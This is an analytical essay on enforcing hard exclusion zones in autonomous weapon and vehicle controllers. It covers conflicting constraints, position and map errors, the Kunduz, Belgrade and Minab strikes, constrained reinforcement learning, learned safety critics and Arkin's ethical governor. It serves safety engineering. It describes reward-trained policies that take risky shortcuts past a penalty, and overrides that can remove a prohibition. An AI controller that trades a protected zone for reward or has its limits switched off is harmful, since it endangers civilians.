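Military airspace plans already contain most of these numbers. *JP 3-09* describes a formal airspace coordination area as a corridor in which friendly aircraft are reasonably safe from their own side's artillery. Planners give the grid coordinates of both ends of its centre line, its width on either side, its lowest and highest altitude, and the hours when it applies. A program could check these limits as written. It has to test a shell's whole path, because a shell can pass through the corridor and still land well clear of it.

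When an exclusion zone applies only at certain times, an action taken before it takes effect can still break the rule. Suppose a zone around a school comes into force at 07:00. A shell fired at 06:59:45 with a flight time of 30 seconds is allowed when fired but lands in an active zone, so the program has to use the time of impact. A vehicle parked in the zone at 06:59:59 can't leave before the rule applies, so its controller must have the schedule early enough to move it out.

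For a moving zone, the centre $q$ becomes a function of time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that must stay at least 30 m from the lead aircraft, which amounts to a circular exclusion zone that moves with the leader. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) describes software that generates such zones in flight, for example as spheres around other drones.

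A zone that moves towards the vehicle needs a larger buffer. If a protected convoy approaches at 10 m/s, it covers 55 m during the 5.5 seconds that the vehicle takes to react and stop, so the buffer grows from 65 m to 120 m. Because the convoy can keep approaching after the vehicle stops, the vehicle may also have to back away, which it would never have to do after stopping outside a fixed zone. The engineer has to state how fast the zone can move before anyone can calculate whether the vehicle will get away in time.

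### When no command is allowed

Each constraint may be reasonable by itself, and two together can still be impossible to obey. Suppose an uncrewed ground vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and has 50 m left in which to stop before a zone. It has to brake at 4 m/s², the most it can do. An ambulance is close behind, with a moving exclusion zone around it, and to stay out of that zone the vehicle may brake at no more than 2 m/s². The braking rate $b$ would have to satisfy

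$$b \ge 4 \quad \text{and} \quad b \le 2.$$

No such number exists, so a program that searches for the best permitted command returns nothing, and the vehicle continues at 20 m/s.

Compromising between the two limits can be worse than choosing one. If the software relaxes both limits and minimises the sum of the squared violations, it brakes at 3 m/s². The vehicle then overruns the first zone by about 17 m and enters the ambulance's zone as well.

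Arnström and Garofalo (2025), in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, rank the constraints instead. Let $Z_1$ be the set of commands that satisfy the most important constraint and $V_2$ a measure of how far a command violates the next one. The controller may use only the commands in

$$\underset{u \in Z_1}{\arg\min}\; V_2(u),$$

that is, those that obey the top constraint and, among these, violate the next one least. If both constraints can hold, this gives the same commands as before. If they conflict, the lower one gives way, and only as far as it must. With the fixed zone on top, the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and the ambulance has to cope. With the ambulance on top, it brakes at 2 m/s² and crosses the edge of the fixed zone at about 14 m/s. The mathematics doesn't say which is better. That depends on what is in the zone and who is in the ambulance, so people have to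 decide it before the vehicle is in use. Arnström and Garofalo tested their method on a self-driving car controller with six ranks of conflicting constraints, and it resolved them in real time.

*Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) notes that robot designers normally treat all safety constraints as equally important. Sometimes this does no harm. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that upper and lower limits on the same quantities, such as an altitude ceiling and floor, always leave some command available. But the proof allows commands of any size, and real motors and brakes have limits. With those limits, several safety requirements may be compatible in only some of the system's states, according to *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear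 Systems* (2026).

The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system for F-16 fighters, ranked its requirements. The system pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, but "prevent collisions" came third, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. It also led to the requirement that the pilot can switch the system off, which a limit without overrides must not allow. A ranking can therefore reintroduce an override if it puts "do not interfere with the operator" above the exclusion zone.

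Ranking produces a command only if the top constraint allows at least one. If the vehicle has 40 m left instead of 50, it needs to brake at 5 m/s² but can manage only 4, so the fixed zone alone leaves no permitted command. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) find the same problem in groups of robots, where limited braking leaves some violation that no increase in the penalty removes. The specification has to name a default for this case. Full braking would be sensible here, though the vehicle would still stop 10 m too far. A larger buffer would have prevented this if the vehicle had started outside the buffer and the zone had not appeared suddenly in front of it.

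### What geometry can express

The rule "Never fire into this compound" passes every test so far. Someone writes down the compound's corners, and the program computes the signed distance to the polygon they form. If the corners are wrong, the program still enforces that polygon exactly.

The rule "never fire at any hospital" names a kind of place but gives no coordinates, so a machine can't check it as written. An engineer can replace it with a list of known hospitals, each bounded by a polygon. A machine can check the new rule, but that rule doesn't protect a field hospital that opened this morning. The alternative is to recognise hospitals from sensor data, which brings back the errors of a learned classifier.

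An exclusion zone is not a useful substitute for the rule "Never fire at a surrendering soldier." The soldier has no fixed coordinates, and he can change from a lawful target to a protected person without moving, because his status depends on what he is doing and what he means by it. A zone could protect him only if someone had already recognised the surrender and drawn the zone around him.

Proportionality is even harder to express as a geometric condition. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A program could compare the two if both were numbers in the same unit, but there is no agreed unit, and the advantage depends on the commander's plan. A commander can make the judgement beforehand and express the result as a zone, for example by closing a market district until evening. The program then enforces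 that zone until evening, even if the facts behind the judgement change sooner.

A shot is therefore not lawful merely because it is outside every zone. In a free-fire area, any weapon system may fire without further coordination, but *JP 3-09* similarly says that the law of war and the rules of engagement still apply there and that the designation does not authorise indiscriminate fire.

Even the no-fire area is only partly geometric, because the doctrine allows two exceptions. The headquarters that set up the area may approve fire into it for a particular mission, and a unit under attack from inside it may fire back with the minimal force needed to defend itself. A computer can check the boundary, but to apply the self-defence exception it would have to recognise an attack and judge how much force is enough. The headquarters' exception is easy to program as a switch, but that switch is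 an override. An engineer who wants a hard constraint therefore has to leave both exceptions out, and the zone then forbids some shots that the doctrine permits, including some that would have saved the unit's own soldiers.

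## Errors in position, maps and no-strike lists

A zone check compares the weapon system's measured position and aim with the stored location of the zone. An error in any of the three can make the check permit a shot into a hospital, even if its code has no bugs.

If a vehicle is 30 m inside a zone but its navigation system places it 50 m further out than it really is, the program computes a signed distance of +20 m and lets the vehicle continue. The error in the signed distance can never exceed the position error, so the buffer formula could cover position error with a single term.

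If the weapon's measured direction is wrong by an angle $\delta$, the aim point at range $L$ shifts sideways by about $L\tan\delta$. A one-degree error shifts it by 17 m at 1 km and 175 m at 10 km, so a margin that is ample for a nearby target may be much too small for a distant one.

If the map puts the zone in the wrong place, the computed distance is wrong by up to the same amount. Leaving aside errors in the range itself, the three errors add up to

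$$d(a) \ge e_p + L\tan\delta + e_z + r,$$

where $d(a)$ is the computed distance from the aim point to the zone, $e_p$ and $e_z$ are the largest errors in the system's position and the zone's, and $r$ is the radius of the weapon's effects. At 3 km, with 5 m of position error, half a degree of pointing error and 10 m of map error, the margin is 41 m before adding $r$.

A margin works only for errors of known size. It does not protect a school that is missing from the data. People rather than learned policies chose the targets in the three strikes below, but a learned controller's zone check would depend on the same kind of data.

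### Kunduz: a correct list that never reached the gun

Early on 3 October 2015, a US AC-130U gunship fired 211 rounds at the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) lists at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later raised the death toll to 42, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

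Since 28 October 2014, the hospital had been on the US military's no-strike list, a database of places its forces may not attack. MSF had also sent the hospital's coordinates to several headquarters as the fighting worsened, and at least 35 people had received them by email.

The gunship's crew did not have the files that showed the hospital when they carried out the strike. They had taken off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing, to support soldiers under fire. A headquarters emailed them the files at 18:47, but a communications system on the aircraft failed at 21:09, and the email reached a crew member's computer only on the day after the strike. Nobody at the headquarters had checked that it arrived or tried another channel.

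The crew meant to strike a government building that the Taliban reportedly held. When the ground force sent the building's coordinates, the gunship was keeping away from an anti-aircraft threat, and the crew could not locate points on the ground precisely from there. The coordinates seemed to fall in the middle of a field, so the crew looked around and found a large compound about 300 m away, which was the hospital. They asked whether this was the target, and the ground commander, who could see neither building, had his air controller confirm it.

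The crew nearly corrected the mistake. When the gunship moved overhead, where its sensors were more accurate, a crew member re-entered the coordinates and saw the right building. The crew then asked the controller for a description. He described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate, which also matched the hospital, and the crew went back to targeting the hospital.

One minute before firing, a crew member radioed the coordinates of the building the gunship was aiming at. The headquarters did not acknowledge them or plot them on a map. MSF staff began calling at 02:19, eleven minutes into the attack. At 02:33 an officer announced in the operations centre that the gunship was hitting the hospital, whose location on the headquarters' digital map matched the coordinates the crew member had radioed. The firing stopped at 02:38.

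The no-strike list was correct and the crew could work out the coordinates of their aim point, but no device on the aircraft compared the two before the first round, and neither did the people who could have. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that its process for approving operations did not require planners to consult the list, and it changed the process within a month. The investigation also found that the ground commander and the aircraft commander had broken the rules of engagement, because nobody at the compound had done anything hostile. An automatic check of the aim point against the list would not have depended on either commander following those rules.

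Such a check would very probably have stopped the strike. The aim point was on the hospital itself, and the match at 02:33 suggests that the gunship's coordinates were accurate enough for the check to detect this. But if the crew had fired earlier, from the distant position, the computed aim point might have been hundreds of metres off, and a check with a narrow margin might have passed it. The aircraft also had to carry the no-strike list. A rule that blocks all fire when the latest list is missing would have left the gunship unable to help the soldiers it had been sent to support. An older copy, loaded on the ground, would have been a better fallback, because even an eleven-month-old copy would have included the hospital.

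The software must also distinguish an area with no protected places from an area with no data, because both can look like an empty list. Each list therefore needs to include the area it covers and when somebody last checked it, so that $s_{\text{data}}$, the data condition in the release permission, becomes false wherever coverage is missing.

### Belgrade: a check that ran and passed

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had proposed bombing the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency, but had only its street address. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), an officer tried to turn the address into coordinates using map techniques that soldiers learn for finding distant points on land, which give only an approximate location. The officer mistook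 the embassy for the headquarters, which was about 300 m away.

Unlike at Kunduz, officials did compare the target with databases of off-limits places. The databases still listed the embassy at the site it had left in 1996, some four miles away, so the comparison found no sensitive building nearby. An automatic zone check using the same data would also have allowed the strike, because it would have computed a clearance of more than 6 km. It would have blocked an attack on the old site. A safety margin wide enough to cover the error would have put most of the city off limits.

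US officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, but nobody entered that address in the databases. The CIA director, George Tenet, explained that analysts built these databases to catalogue targets, so they paid little attention to places that were not targets. He also thought it impossible to keep the databases current for every city in the world.

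The review of the target was circular. Reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database in which an analyst had already entered the same coordinates, so the two matched. A second source can reveal an error only if its information did not come from the first.

### Minab: a school recorded as a military site

On 28 February 2026 two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The facts are less settled than for the other two strikes. In October the Pentagon still called its investigation ongoing and had not released a report, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what follows therefore comes from anonymous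 officials.

The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), citing the New York Times, describes a preliminary finding that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images from 2016 showed a separate entrance to the school and a fence between it and the base, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database, as Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reported.

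An automatic check would have blocked the missiles if the school had its own entry on a no-strike list, and let them through if it did not. The school seems unlikely to have had an entry, because the main database still treated the building as part of the base. Of the three strikes, a working zone check would therefore have stopped Kunduz but not Belgrade, and probably not Minab.

A check on the age of the data might have worked better at Minab. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting software flagged records needing re-verification, but commanders set the warnings aside to move quickly. A warning that a commander can dismiss is a soft constraint. A hard constraint would keep the release permission off until someone had re-verified the record.

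The rule would have held back many attacks on real military sites along with the one on the Minab building. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Aydogan reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. The rule can also fail if reviewers renew the date on a record without correcting it. Zee News reports that analysts reviewed the Minab building again after 2019 and left the main database unchanged.

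The same outlet reported that some US Central Command staff had expected Maven, an AI system that combines intelligence from many sources, to flag old or conflicting information. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Software can find conflicts only between sources it can read, and the 2019 note was not in one of them. NDTV reported that targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public websites such as Google Maps and passing anomalies to a person. This would supply the independent source that the reviewers at Belgrade lacked. But public maps also have errors, and in a war someone may add false entries to protect a military site, so a mismatch is a better reason to withhold fire and check again than to redraw a zone automatically.

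### How far to trust a position

Even a perfect map is of little use if the vehicle's position is unknown. Satellite navigation can be denied or falsified, and every other position sensor has its own errors. Engineers therefore ask for integrity as well as accuracy, which describes only the usual error. A system with integrity also gives a bound on the error, with a stated probability that the error exceeds it, and raises an alarm when it can no longer support that bound.

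If a receiver's error in one direction follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 m, the error is below 6 m about 95% of the time. A brochure might reasonably advertise 6 m as the receiver's accuracy, but if an engineer used it as $e_p$, one reading in twenty would fall outside the buffer's allowance. To reduce that chance to one in ten million, $e_p$ has to be 16 m.

As with the probabilistic constraints described earlier, small chances of error add up. At ten readings a second, a one-in-ten-million chance of error per reading could come to as much as 0.4% per hour. An exclusion zone can therefore be a hard constraint in the program but depend on a measurement that is only very probably right.

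The 16 m figure also holds only if the receiver works normally. A receiver that follows a false signal may report a small error while it is kilometres off, so the system needs an independent position estimate. An inertial navigation unit can provide one without any outside signal, by measuring acceleration and rotation and adding them up from a known starting point.

Let the satellite position $p_1$ have a bound $e_1$ and the inertial position $p_2$ a bound $e_2$. If both bounds hold, then

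$$\lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert \le e_1 + e_2.$$

If two sensors have position error bounds of 16 m and 40 m, readings more than 56 m apart prove that at least one sensor has exceeded its bound. Identifying which one requires a third sensor and the assumption that only one of the three is wrong.

Even when the gap between the inertial and satellite positions is too small to trigger an alarm, the satellite position can be 96 m from the truth, because the inertial position may be 40 m off and the satellite position another 56 m off in the same direction. The 16 m bound is therefore too small if the zone check has to work despite a false signal. In that case, the designer has to use 96 m around the satellite position or 40 m around the inertial one.

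The comparison also requires the sensors to be independent. Many navigation systems continually correct the inertial unit with the satellite receiver. This improves accuracy, but a slowly shifting false signal can then move both positions in the same wrong direction without making them disagree. One remedy is to keep a separate inertial estimate that the receiver cannot correct, although it will drift more.

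The designer sets the largest error bound at which the system may operate normally. If the bound exceeds this limit, or the sensors disagree by more than their bounds allow, the system treats its position as lost. The time taken to detect the loss adds to the delay in the buffer formula. At 20 m/s, a six-second detection time adds 120 m to the buffer.

### After position is lost

The simplest default is to withhold fire, as the data condition in the release permission already requires. But an enemy who can block satellite signals can then stop the weapon from firing, and a designer who finds that unacceptable will be tempted to add a bypass.

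A weapon that has lost its position may still hit its target accurately. A camera can keep a building in the centre of the image without coordinates, but it can't show whether the building is on a no-strike list. The Kunduz crew hit the building they were looking at. Accurate aim is therefore no reason to restore release permission.

Returning to base can be unsafe for a vehicle that doesn't know where it is, because it may cross a zone on the way. To return safely, it needs some estimate of its position and enough clear ground around the route.

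The third default is to continue on inertial navigation and enlarge the buffer as the position becomes less certain. Small errors in measured acceleration add up to a growing error in speed, and this adds up to a still faster-growing error in position. A simple bound after $t$ seconds is

$$e(t) = e_0 + v_e t + \tfrac{1}{2} a_e t^2,$$

where $e_0$ is the position error when the signal was lost, $v_e$ the largest speed error at that moment and $a_e$ the largest constant error in measured acceleration. Errors in measured rotation add a further term, which this example leaves out.

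The ground vehicle from the earlier buffer calculation travels at 20 m/s and needs 60 m to react and brake. In this example, $e_0$ is 5 m, $v_e$ is 0.1 m/s and $a_e$ is 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravitational acceleration.

| Time since loss | Position error bound | Buffer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 m | 65 m |
| 1 minute | 29 m | 89 m |
| 2 minutes | 89 m | 149 m |
| 5 minutes | 485 m | 545 m |
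| 10 minutes | 1,865 m | 1,925 m |

For the first minute the loss hardly matters. After ten minutes the buffer is nearly 2 km wide, and in a city with several hospitals there may be no permitted ground left. If the vehicle drives along a road midway between two zones, 500 m from the edge of each, the buffers meet after about 285 seconds. The program has to act before then, because afterwards it cannot rule out that the vehicle is too close to one of the zones, and it cannot determine which way to turn.

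A ground vehicle can stop, and its position error then stops growing because its wheels show that its speed is zero. If it returns to a base 3 km away instead, the drive takes 150 seconds and the buffer reaches about 190 m, so the last stretch of the route needs at least that much clearance on both sides. A planner can check this before departure. The same calculation shows that an inertial unit with a tenth of the acceleration error would give the vehicle between the two zones about 14 minutes instead of less than five.

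Withholding fire and moving to safety address different parts of the problem, so a sensible design does both. It removes release permission at once and uses the inertial estimate only to stop or leave. The growing buffer could in principle also permit shots far from any zone, but the margin around the aim point must include the position error, and after five minutes that margin would be at least 485 m.

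None of the three defaults is enough for a one-way attack drone, which is itself the warhead and usually lacks the fuel to return. Its designers must choose in advance where it will come down, and it must get there before the expanding buffers surround it.

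## Why a limit learned by the policy is not a fixed limit

A zone check needs coordinates, a current map and a known position, and any of these may be missing. A developer could instead train the policy to avoid protected places, the same way it learns to fly or aim. This often makes violations rarer, but the limit then exists only in the network's weights, where an engineer can't read it. How reliably the policy obeys it depends on the situations that came up in training.

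### A penalty in the reward

The simplest way to teach a policy a limit is to subtract points from its reward whenever it breaks the limit. Suppose a shortcut along the edge of a hospital's zone earns 5 extra points, and entering the zone loses 100. The shortcut raises the expected reward whenever the chance of entering is below 5%, so a policy that has learned its task perfectly will take it on every flight even at a 4% risk. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points lowers the threshold to 0.05%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

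In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery drone that earned points for reaching its destination and lost points for hitting a building, while wind sometimes pushed it off course. The drone learned to fly the shortest and narrowest path between the buildings, at a relatively high risk of a crash. In another simulation, a drone trained with penalties eventually learned to avoid a second drone that was trying to hit it, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that even a fully trained policy may choose an unsafe action.

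### A cap on the average

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward and the violations in separate accounts. During an episode, meaning one complete simulated run, each step has a cost, for example 1 inside the zone and 0 outside. Let $R$ be the episode's total reward, $C$ its total cost and $d$ a budget that the developer chooses. The algorithm then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

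$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over many episodes. A common method maximises $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)$. It raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under budget, so $\lambda$ is a penalty that the algorithm adjusts by itself.

A cap on average cost lets single episodes exceed it by a lot. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a budget of 25 that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten, for an average of only 10. More generally, because costs are never negative, the share of episodes that cost $k$ or more can be as high as $d/k$ under a budget of $d$. With a budget of 25, a quarter of all episodes could cost 100.

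An episode within this budget can still include 25 steps inside the zone. At ten steps a second, that is 2.5 seconds, enough time for a drone flying at 50 m/s to travel 125 m.

A budget of zero would solve this only if the algorithm knew the true average cost. Costs that are never negative can average zero only if violations have no chance of happening, but the algorithm has to estimate the average from a limited number of runs. If 1,000 runs contain no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Tetteh and Fleming add that, with neural networks, the method that adjusts $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee that the policy keeps even the average cost within the budget.

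Somebody can also change the budget. *CRAX* (2026), a set of standard tests for these algorithms, counts leaving a permitted region against a budget that researchers can adjust. This is useful for research, but on a weapon, anyone who could retrain the policy with a larger budget could loosen the limit, and the new network would look much like the old one.

### How often trained policies break their limits

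Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots that had to reach goals among hazards. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, with a total penalty limit of 25. They ran every trained policy for 100 new episodes and averaged the ten highest penalty totals.

On the easiest task, the three highest-scoring algorithms had average costs of 47 to 52, about twice the budget. Only one algorithm kept its average cost within budget, at 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It scored only 2.9 points, compared with about 25 for the top three. On the other two tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had costs of 246 to 455, up to 18 times the budget.

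Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, some aimed directly at the worst episodes. As they tightened these constraints, the robots almost stopped reaching their goals, yet the worst tenth of episodes still had a cost of about 130 or more.

The results were much better for simulated running and walking robots with a speed limit. Several methods kept even the worst tenth within budget while the robots still moved well, and one policy stayed within budget in 199 of 200 episodes. A possible reason is that a robot can run well while staying under a speed limit, whereas hazards in the way of a goal force it to choose between avoiding them and reaching the goal. Tetteh and Fleming call this an association, since most of their results come from only three training runs. If they are right, an exclusion zone beside a target probably resembles the navigation tasks, where learned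 limits did badly.

### Outside the training conditions

These policies were at least trained and tested on the same kind of task. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated diabetes patients. They used one patient for each age group and type of diabetes in training, then tested the policies on different patients. The safety criteria were blood sugar within the target range more than 80% of the time and a risk score below 5.

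Seven of the eight algorithms met both criteria on the training patients. None met either criterion on the new patients, and the seven kept those patients' blood sugar in range only 74% to 78% of the time, a drop of 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth did badly on both groups. The test was hard because there were so few training patients and the test episodes were longer than those in training. More varied training would probably have narrowed the gap. A weapon's developers can also vary their simulations, but they can't foresee every way a war will change how a city looks.

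*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* expresses the problem as a formula. If a policy breaks its limit with probability $\alpha$ in the conditions it trained for, then after conditions change by an amount $\delta$ the probability is at most

$$\alpha + L\delta,$$

where $L$ measures how sensitive violations are to the change. According to *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this holds if the system's behaviour and the cost change smoothly with conditions. An engineer can rarely know $\delta$ before the change happens. The signed distance to a polygon has no such term, and a given position and map produce the same number in sunshine, snow or smoke.

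### A learned safety critic

A safety critic is a second network that predicts whether a state or command will soon lead to a violation. Developers label simulated runs by what happened next, train the critic on the labels, and use its predictions to penalize the policy in training or to check it during operation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) tested one on simulated four-legged robots. The critic reduced catastrophic failures when the robots were pushed or the terrain changed, and the robots performed their task about as well as they did without it.

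A critic is less accurate where it has few training examples. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes critics trained almost entirely on the actions of a cautious policy. In operation, they evaluate a policy that is carrying out a task, and its actions were probably not in their training data. *EigenSafe* (2025) acknowledges that its method may fail to distinguish safe regions from regions where it has little data.

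*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how this can happen with a simulated car and two forbidden regions. The training data contained no example of the car entering one of them. With no such example to learn from, the world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, predicted that a car entering the region would jump out to a safe place. A critic trained on such predictions rates driving into the region as safe.

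### Recognising a hospital

A learned recogniser looks for protected objects in camera images, so unlike a geometric check, it can in principle find a hospital that is missing from every list. But it can also miss a listed hospital if smoke hides the sign or the roof has collapsed.

A recogniser that finds 99% of protected objects has a 63% chance of at least one miss in 100 encounters, if the misses are independent.

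The misses may also cluster. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 encounters happen in familiar conditions, where the recogniser misses 0.2% of protected objects, and 50 in unfamiliar ones, where it misses 16%. It then misses about two objects in the first group and eight in the second. It still recognises 99% overall, but in unfamiliar conditions it misses nearly one protected object in six. Two independent looks would reduce a 1% miss rate to 0.01%, but two camera frames of the same smoke-covered roof are far from independent, so checking more frames helps less than that.

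*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports this kind of cluster. In a simulation, a ball moved through a maze in which a block appeared in a random place, and a learned filter had to refuse any push that would make the ball hit the block or a wall. The filter received a compressed version of the camera image. The researchers set its threshold to miss about 2% of dangerous pushes, and in testing it missed 1.8%. But it missed 15% of the pushes that were dangerous only because of the block.

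The compression had discarded the block. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, making the same push dangerous in one and safe in the other. The filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. When they trained a separate image encoder only on safety labels, the miss rate for the block fell to 3%. A better recogniser can therefore fix a known cluster of misses, but the developers first have to find it, and this one was not visible in the overall miss rate.

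### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor" to apply legal rules to a robot's choice of target. It sits between the controller and the weapon and examines each lethal action before the robot carries it out. Its constraints come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, according to Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a synopsis of his 2009 book.

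The prototype, which Arkin and two colleagues built in a simulator with funding from the US Army, works as follows:

1. The controller proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the mission area" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. If any prohibition applies, it suppresses the attack.
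4. If none applies, it looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, it also suppresses the attack.
5. It searches for a way to carry out the attack that breaks no prohibition and keeps the expected harm to civilians within a limit that depends on the target's importance. If it finds none, the robot holds fire.

In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the controller proposed an attack. The governor blocked it because cemeteries were on its list of cultural landmarks.

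This resembles the interlock chain on a naval gun, and for the cemetery it may work as well as one if the cemetery's location comes from a correct map. Other inputs to the governor come from perception. If the recogniser fails to report a surrender or a field hospital, the prohibition isn't triggered, and the governor applies its rules correctly to a false description. The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb ‘killer robots’* relays a claim from The Economist that it is possible to encode the Geneva Conventions into AI weapons, though such proposals are "not on the table". But the weapon would also have to establish that the person in front of it is wounded, which is harder than encoding the rule.

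Arkin accepted that his design assumes accurate recognition, which he believed would eventually be possible even in the confusion of battle. Until then, the design requires a certainty score for each target, and the robot may not attack if the score is below a threshold set for the mission, though it can move to get a better view. He also argued that robots need only obey the law more reliably than soldiers do, and cited a US Army survey in which soldiers back from Iraq expressed tolerance for abuse and torture.

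The threshold helps only when the recogniser becomes less certain in unfamiliar situations, and Seo and colleagues warn that learned safety filters can be overconfident in just these situations. The comparison with soldiers may be right, and it is a serious argument about total deaths, but it is again a claim about averages. A robot that makes half as many unlawful attacks as a soldier still makes some, so this standard doesn't set a fixed limit that protects any particular hospital.

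The governor also allowed overrides. Each constraint had a switch that marked it as active or inactive, partly so that operators could set it aside, although changing the stored laws of war required permission from two people. Communications of the ACM reported that a companion component, the responsibility advisor, included a "negative override". If this override can only stop the robot, it never takes the system outside the envelope, so it is compatible with a hard constraint. The switch on each constraint, however, can remove a prohibition.

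### Learned outputs that can only restrict

A designer can combine the two kinds of limit by letting a learned component add restrictions but never remove one. For firing, let $F$ be the release permission from the fixed checks, and let $m$ be true when the recogniser reports a protected object. The new permission is

$$F' = F \wedge \neg m,$$

where $\neg$ means "not". If the aim point is inside a listed zone, $F$ is false, and then $F'$ is false whatever the value of $m$. As with the firing cutout on a naval gun, this holds however badly the learned component works, as long as its output acts only as one more switch in series and can't alter the map.

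A protected zone on the map has to block fire whatever the recogniser reports. If the software instead added a score from the map to a score from the recogniser and permitted fire when the total was high enough, a high-confidence identification of a tank could outweigh the map. The recogniser could also override the map if it were allowed to cancel a zone because the hospital looked abandoned. It might be right about the hospital, but the limit would then depend on the recogniser's accuracy. People have to correct an outdated zone by changing the list, outside the weapon's own decision loop.

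Seo and colleagues use a similar principle for unfamiliar situations. They train several networks to predict what happens next and measure how much they disagree. Let $u$ be this disagreement, $\epsilon$ the largest acceptable value and $\ell$ the ordinary safety margin, which is negative in a known failure. The new margin is

$$\min\{\ell,\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The minimum is never larger than $\ell$, so disagreement can make a situation count as unsafe but can't make a known failure count as safe. In their work $\ell$ is itself a learned quantity. With the signed distance to a mapped zone in its place, the formula would keep the fixed limit and add caution in unfamiliar surroundings.

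For movement, the two kinds of limit can conflict. Suppose a vehicle has to turn left to avoid a hospital's zone, and the recogniser mistakes a shadow on the left for a crowd. The fixed limit permits only a left turn and the learned restriction forbids it, so no permitted command remains. The ranking method described earlier resolves this by giving the fixed zone priority over the learned restriction. If a crowd really were there, the same ranking would send the vehicle towards it. The designers have to accept this risk beforehand or leave enough room around the zone for the vehicle to stop.

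### The cost in needless refusals

A restrict-only recogniser can block a lawful shot, though it can't cause a shot into a listed zone. Suppose 20 of 1,000 possible targets are protected, and the recogniser identifies 99% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It blocks about 20 attacks correctly and 49 needlessly, so about seven in ten blocks are mistakes.

Lowering the miss rate makes this worse. Mootz and colleagues measured how many safe pushes their filters refused at different settings:

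| Permitted miss rate | Safe pushes refused, ordinary encoder | Safe pushes refused, separate safety encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

The refusals also affected how often the ball reached its goal. With no filter, it reached 72% of the reachable goals. At the 2% setting, this fell to 39% with the ordinary encoder but stayed at 72% with the separate one. A good recogniser can therefore interfere with the task much less than a poor one, at least in one simulated maze.

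On a weapon, a needless refusal can leave soldiers without support or a ship without defence. An enemy could provoke refusals by putting hospital emblems on military sites, which the law of war forbids. Crews who see many needless refusals will ask for a way to switch the recogniser off. If the designers agree, the switch should disconnect only the learned restriction and leave the fixed zones in force.

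### What only recognition can protect

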